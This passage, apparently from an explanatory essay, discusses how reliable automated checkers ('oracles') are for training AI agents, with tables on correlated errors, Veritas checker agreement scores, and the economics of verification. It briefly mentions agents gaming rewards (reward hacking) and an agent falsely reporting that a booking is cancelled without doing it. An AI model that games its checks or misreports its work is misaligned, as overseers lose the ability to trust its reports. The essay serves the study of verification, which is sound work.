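False negatives are a bigger problem in long tasks like these, because an agent has to pass every step. If the checkers failed only 3% of correct steps, a perfect agent would complete 78% of eight-step tasks (0.97⁸). The best real agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5%, so at that error rate many of its failures would be due to its own mistakes.

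Attacks on an oracle reveal only the weaknesses that the attackers think of. They still predict how reliable the oracle will be in training better than its accuracy on ordinary outputs does, because they apply some of the same optimisation pressure as training.

### Oracles that pull in opposite directions

One oracle can make up for another's weaknesses if the easiest way to satisfy one fails the other. Regehr gives an example from his work on compilers. To speed up a program, a compiler needs to work out facts about the numbers in it. This analysis is sound if it never claims anything false, and precise if it claims as much as possible.

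Suppose *x* is a whole number between 0 and 10, and a compiler must determine which values *x* + 1 can take. An agent rewarded only for soundness could always answer "any number", which is sound but useless. An agent rewarded only for precision could always answer "exactly 5", which is very precise but usually wrong. The best answer under both measures is "between 1 and 11", which is also the useful one. When Regehr gave Codex tools that checked both properties, it wrote better analyses than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his group's earlier research. It also wrote very long ones, because nothing limited their length.

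Regehr doesn't know of a good automatic check for a program's overall structure, needless complexity, visual polish or some kinds of security flaw, so agents can do badly on these no matter how many oracles a developer combines. The same problem arises with a teacher's unmeasured hours.

Using two oracles for the same property helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the example where 1% of answers are right, suppose two oracles each accept 2% of wrong answers, and an answer must pass both.

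| Overlap between the oracles' mistakes | Wrong answers that pass both | Accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond chance | 0.04% | 96% |
| The second repeats half of the first's mistakes | 1% | 50% |
| Complete | 2% | 34% |

Two language models trained on similar text may well share many mistakes, while a random program generator and a human code reviewer probably share few.

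Oracles also become less effective with use. Compiler developers who have used Csmith for years eventually fix nearly every bug it can find, and the remaining bugs are ones that the kind of program it generates can't trigger. YARPGen, a newer tool, then found many bugs that Csmith had missed. Qwen Team argues that developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers for the same reason. It did this by updating its list of shortcuts during training.

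### Having AI write the oracle

Most real tasks come with no oracle, and writing one by hand takes time. Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, has a coding agent write the checker from the task description before anyone has attempted the task. One of its rules is to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. An agent attempting the task can write "the booking is cancelled" without cancelling anything, so if its report conflicts with the database, the checker must go by the database.

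Zhang and colleagues measure how well these checkers agree with official ones using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half of all attempts deserve to pass and the checker passes half, chance agreement is 50%. A kappa of 0.8 then means the checker's verdicts agree with the correct ones 90% of the time.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
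| --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The researchers designed Veritas using tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, so the two lower scores are probably a better guide to how it would do on new kinds of task. If half of all attempts deserved to pass, 0.47 would mean about 73% agreement, which is much too low for training an agent on hard tasks. When the checkers were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work, which is less dangerous than accepting incorrect work.

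This comparison used the correct, damaged and unfinished solutions described above. Nobody trained an agent against the new checkers, so the results provide little evidence of how robust those checkers are.

### Why people choose cheap oracles

A good oracle can take more work to build than the thing it checks. Proving that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification took around 20 person-years, several times the effort of writing it. Human review is impossible at the scale of modern training. Spending one minute on each of the 100 million attempts in Reflection's training run would take one person about 830 working years.

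Protecting against gaming can also reduce performance. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) cut reward hacking by up to 54.6% in small simulated environments, but this reduced performance by 9.1%.

For someone who bears all the consequences, checking an output is worthwhile if:

cost of the check < chance of an error × damage from the error

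This assumes the check catches every error. Also, the person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the damage. Suppose a company uses an AI system whose output is worth $100 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and 10% of outputs are wrong. A thorough check costs $50. A wrong output that nobody catches costs the company $200 and other people $1,000.

| | Company's average gain | Everyone's average gain |
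| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every output | $40 | $40 |
| Check nothing | $70 | −$30 |

The company does better by not checking, although everyone together does worse. If the law made it pay for the other $1,000 of damage, it would check.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly with computing power, while verifying the result is limited by human time and experience, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check keeps growing. Early AI products succeeded in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the output in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks, it becomes profitable for companies to use work that nobody has verified and leave others with the risk.

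Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check the work. Experts learn judgement by doing junior work, which is the easiest to automate. They then help train their replacements by writing down what they know. The remedies Catalini and colleagues propose include making companies liable for the damage and funding verification tools as a public good.

The argument about incentives is convincing and doesn't depend on AI, since a state with rising test scores has a similar reason not to check them. The assumption that human time will keep limiting verification is weaker. Regehr's tools checked about 400,000 programs while he slept, and a proof checker can confirm millions of lines that nobody reads. But people spent years building these tools, which work only for properties that somebody can define exactly.

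### Who checks the checker?

Every method of measuring an oracle relies on another oracle. Zhang and colleagues judged AI-written checkers against official ones. They first had to test the official checkers with damaged solutions, and they decided the surprising cases by hand. Shihab and colleagues detect reward hacking partly by checking whether the reward has stopped tracking the true goal. This works in a simulation where the researchers have defined the true goal, but a developer who could measure that goal so easily would have used it as the reward.

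The regress can stop at something simple enough for people to inspect directly, such as a proof checker's kernel. For most tasks it stops at human judgement, which is slow and fallible but only has to cover a sample. If experts thoroughly examine 300 accepted outputs picked at random and find no mistakes, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all accepted outputs are wrong. At an hour per output, this would take one person about two months, however many outputs the oracle has judged.

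Using another AI system to examine the outputs would be faster, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence because AI systems tend to miss the same faults. Their warning seems right as a default, though one can test it by giving the examiner some outputs with known faults and counting how many it finds.

Human experts can't settle every case either, because people often don't know exactly what they want. Qwen Team notes that users may be unable to state all their expectations until they see an output that violates one. A sample of 300 outputs can reveal such cases, but the result applies only to the system that produced them, so the developer needs a new sample if training continues against the same oracle.
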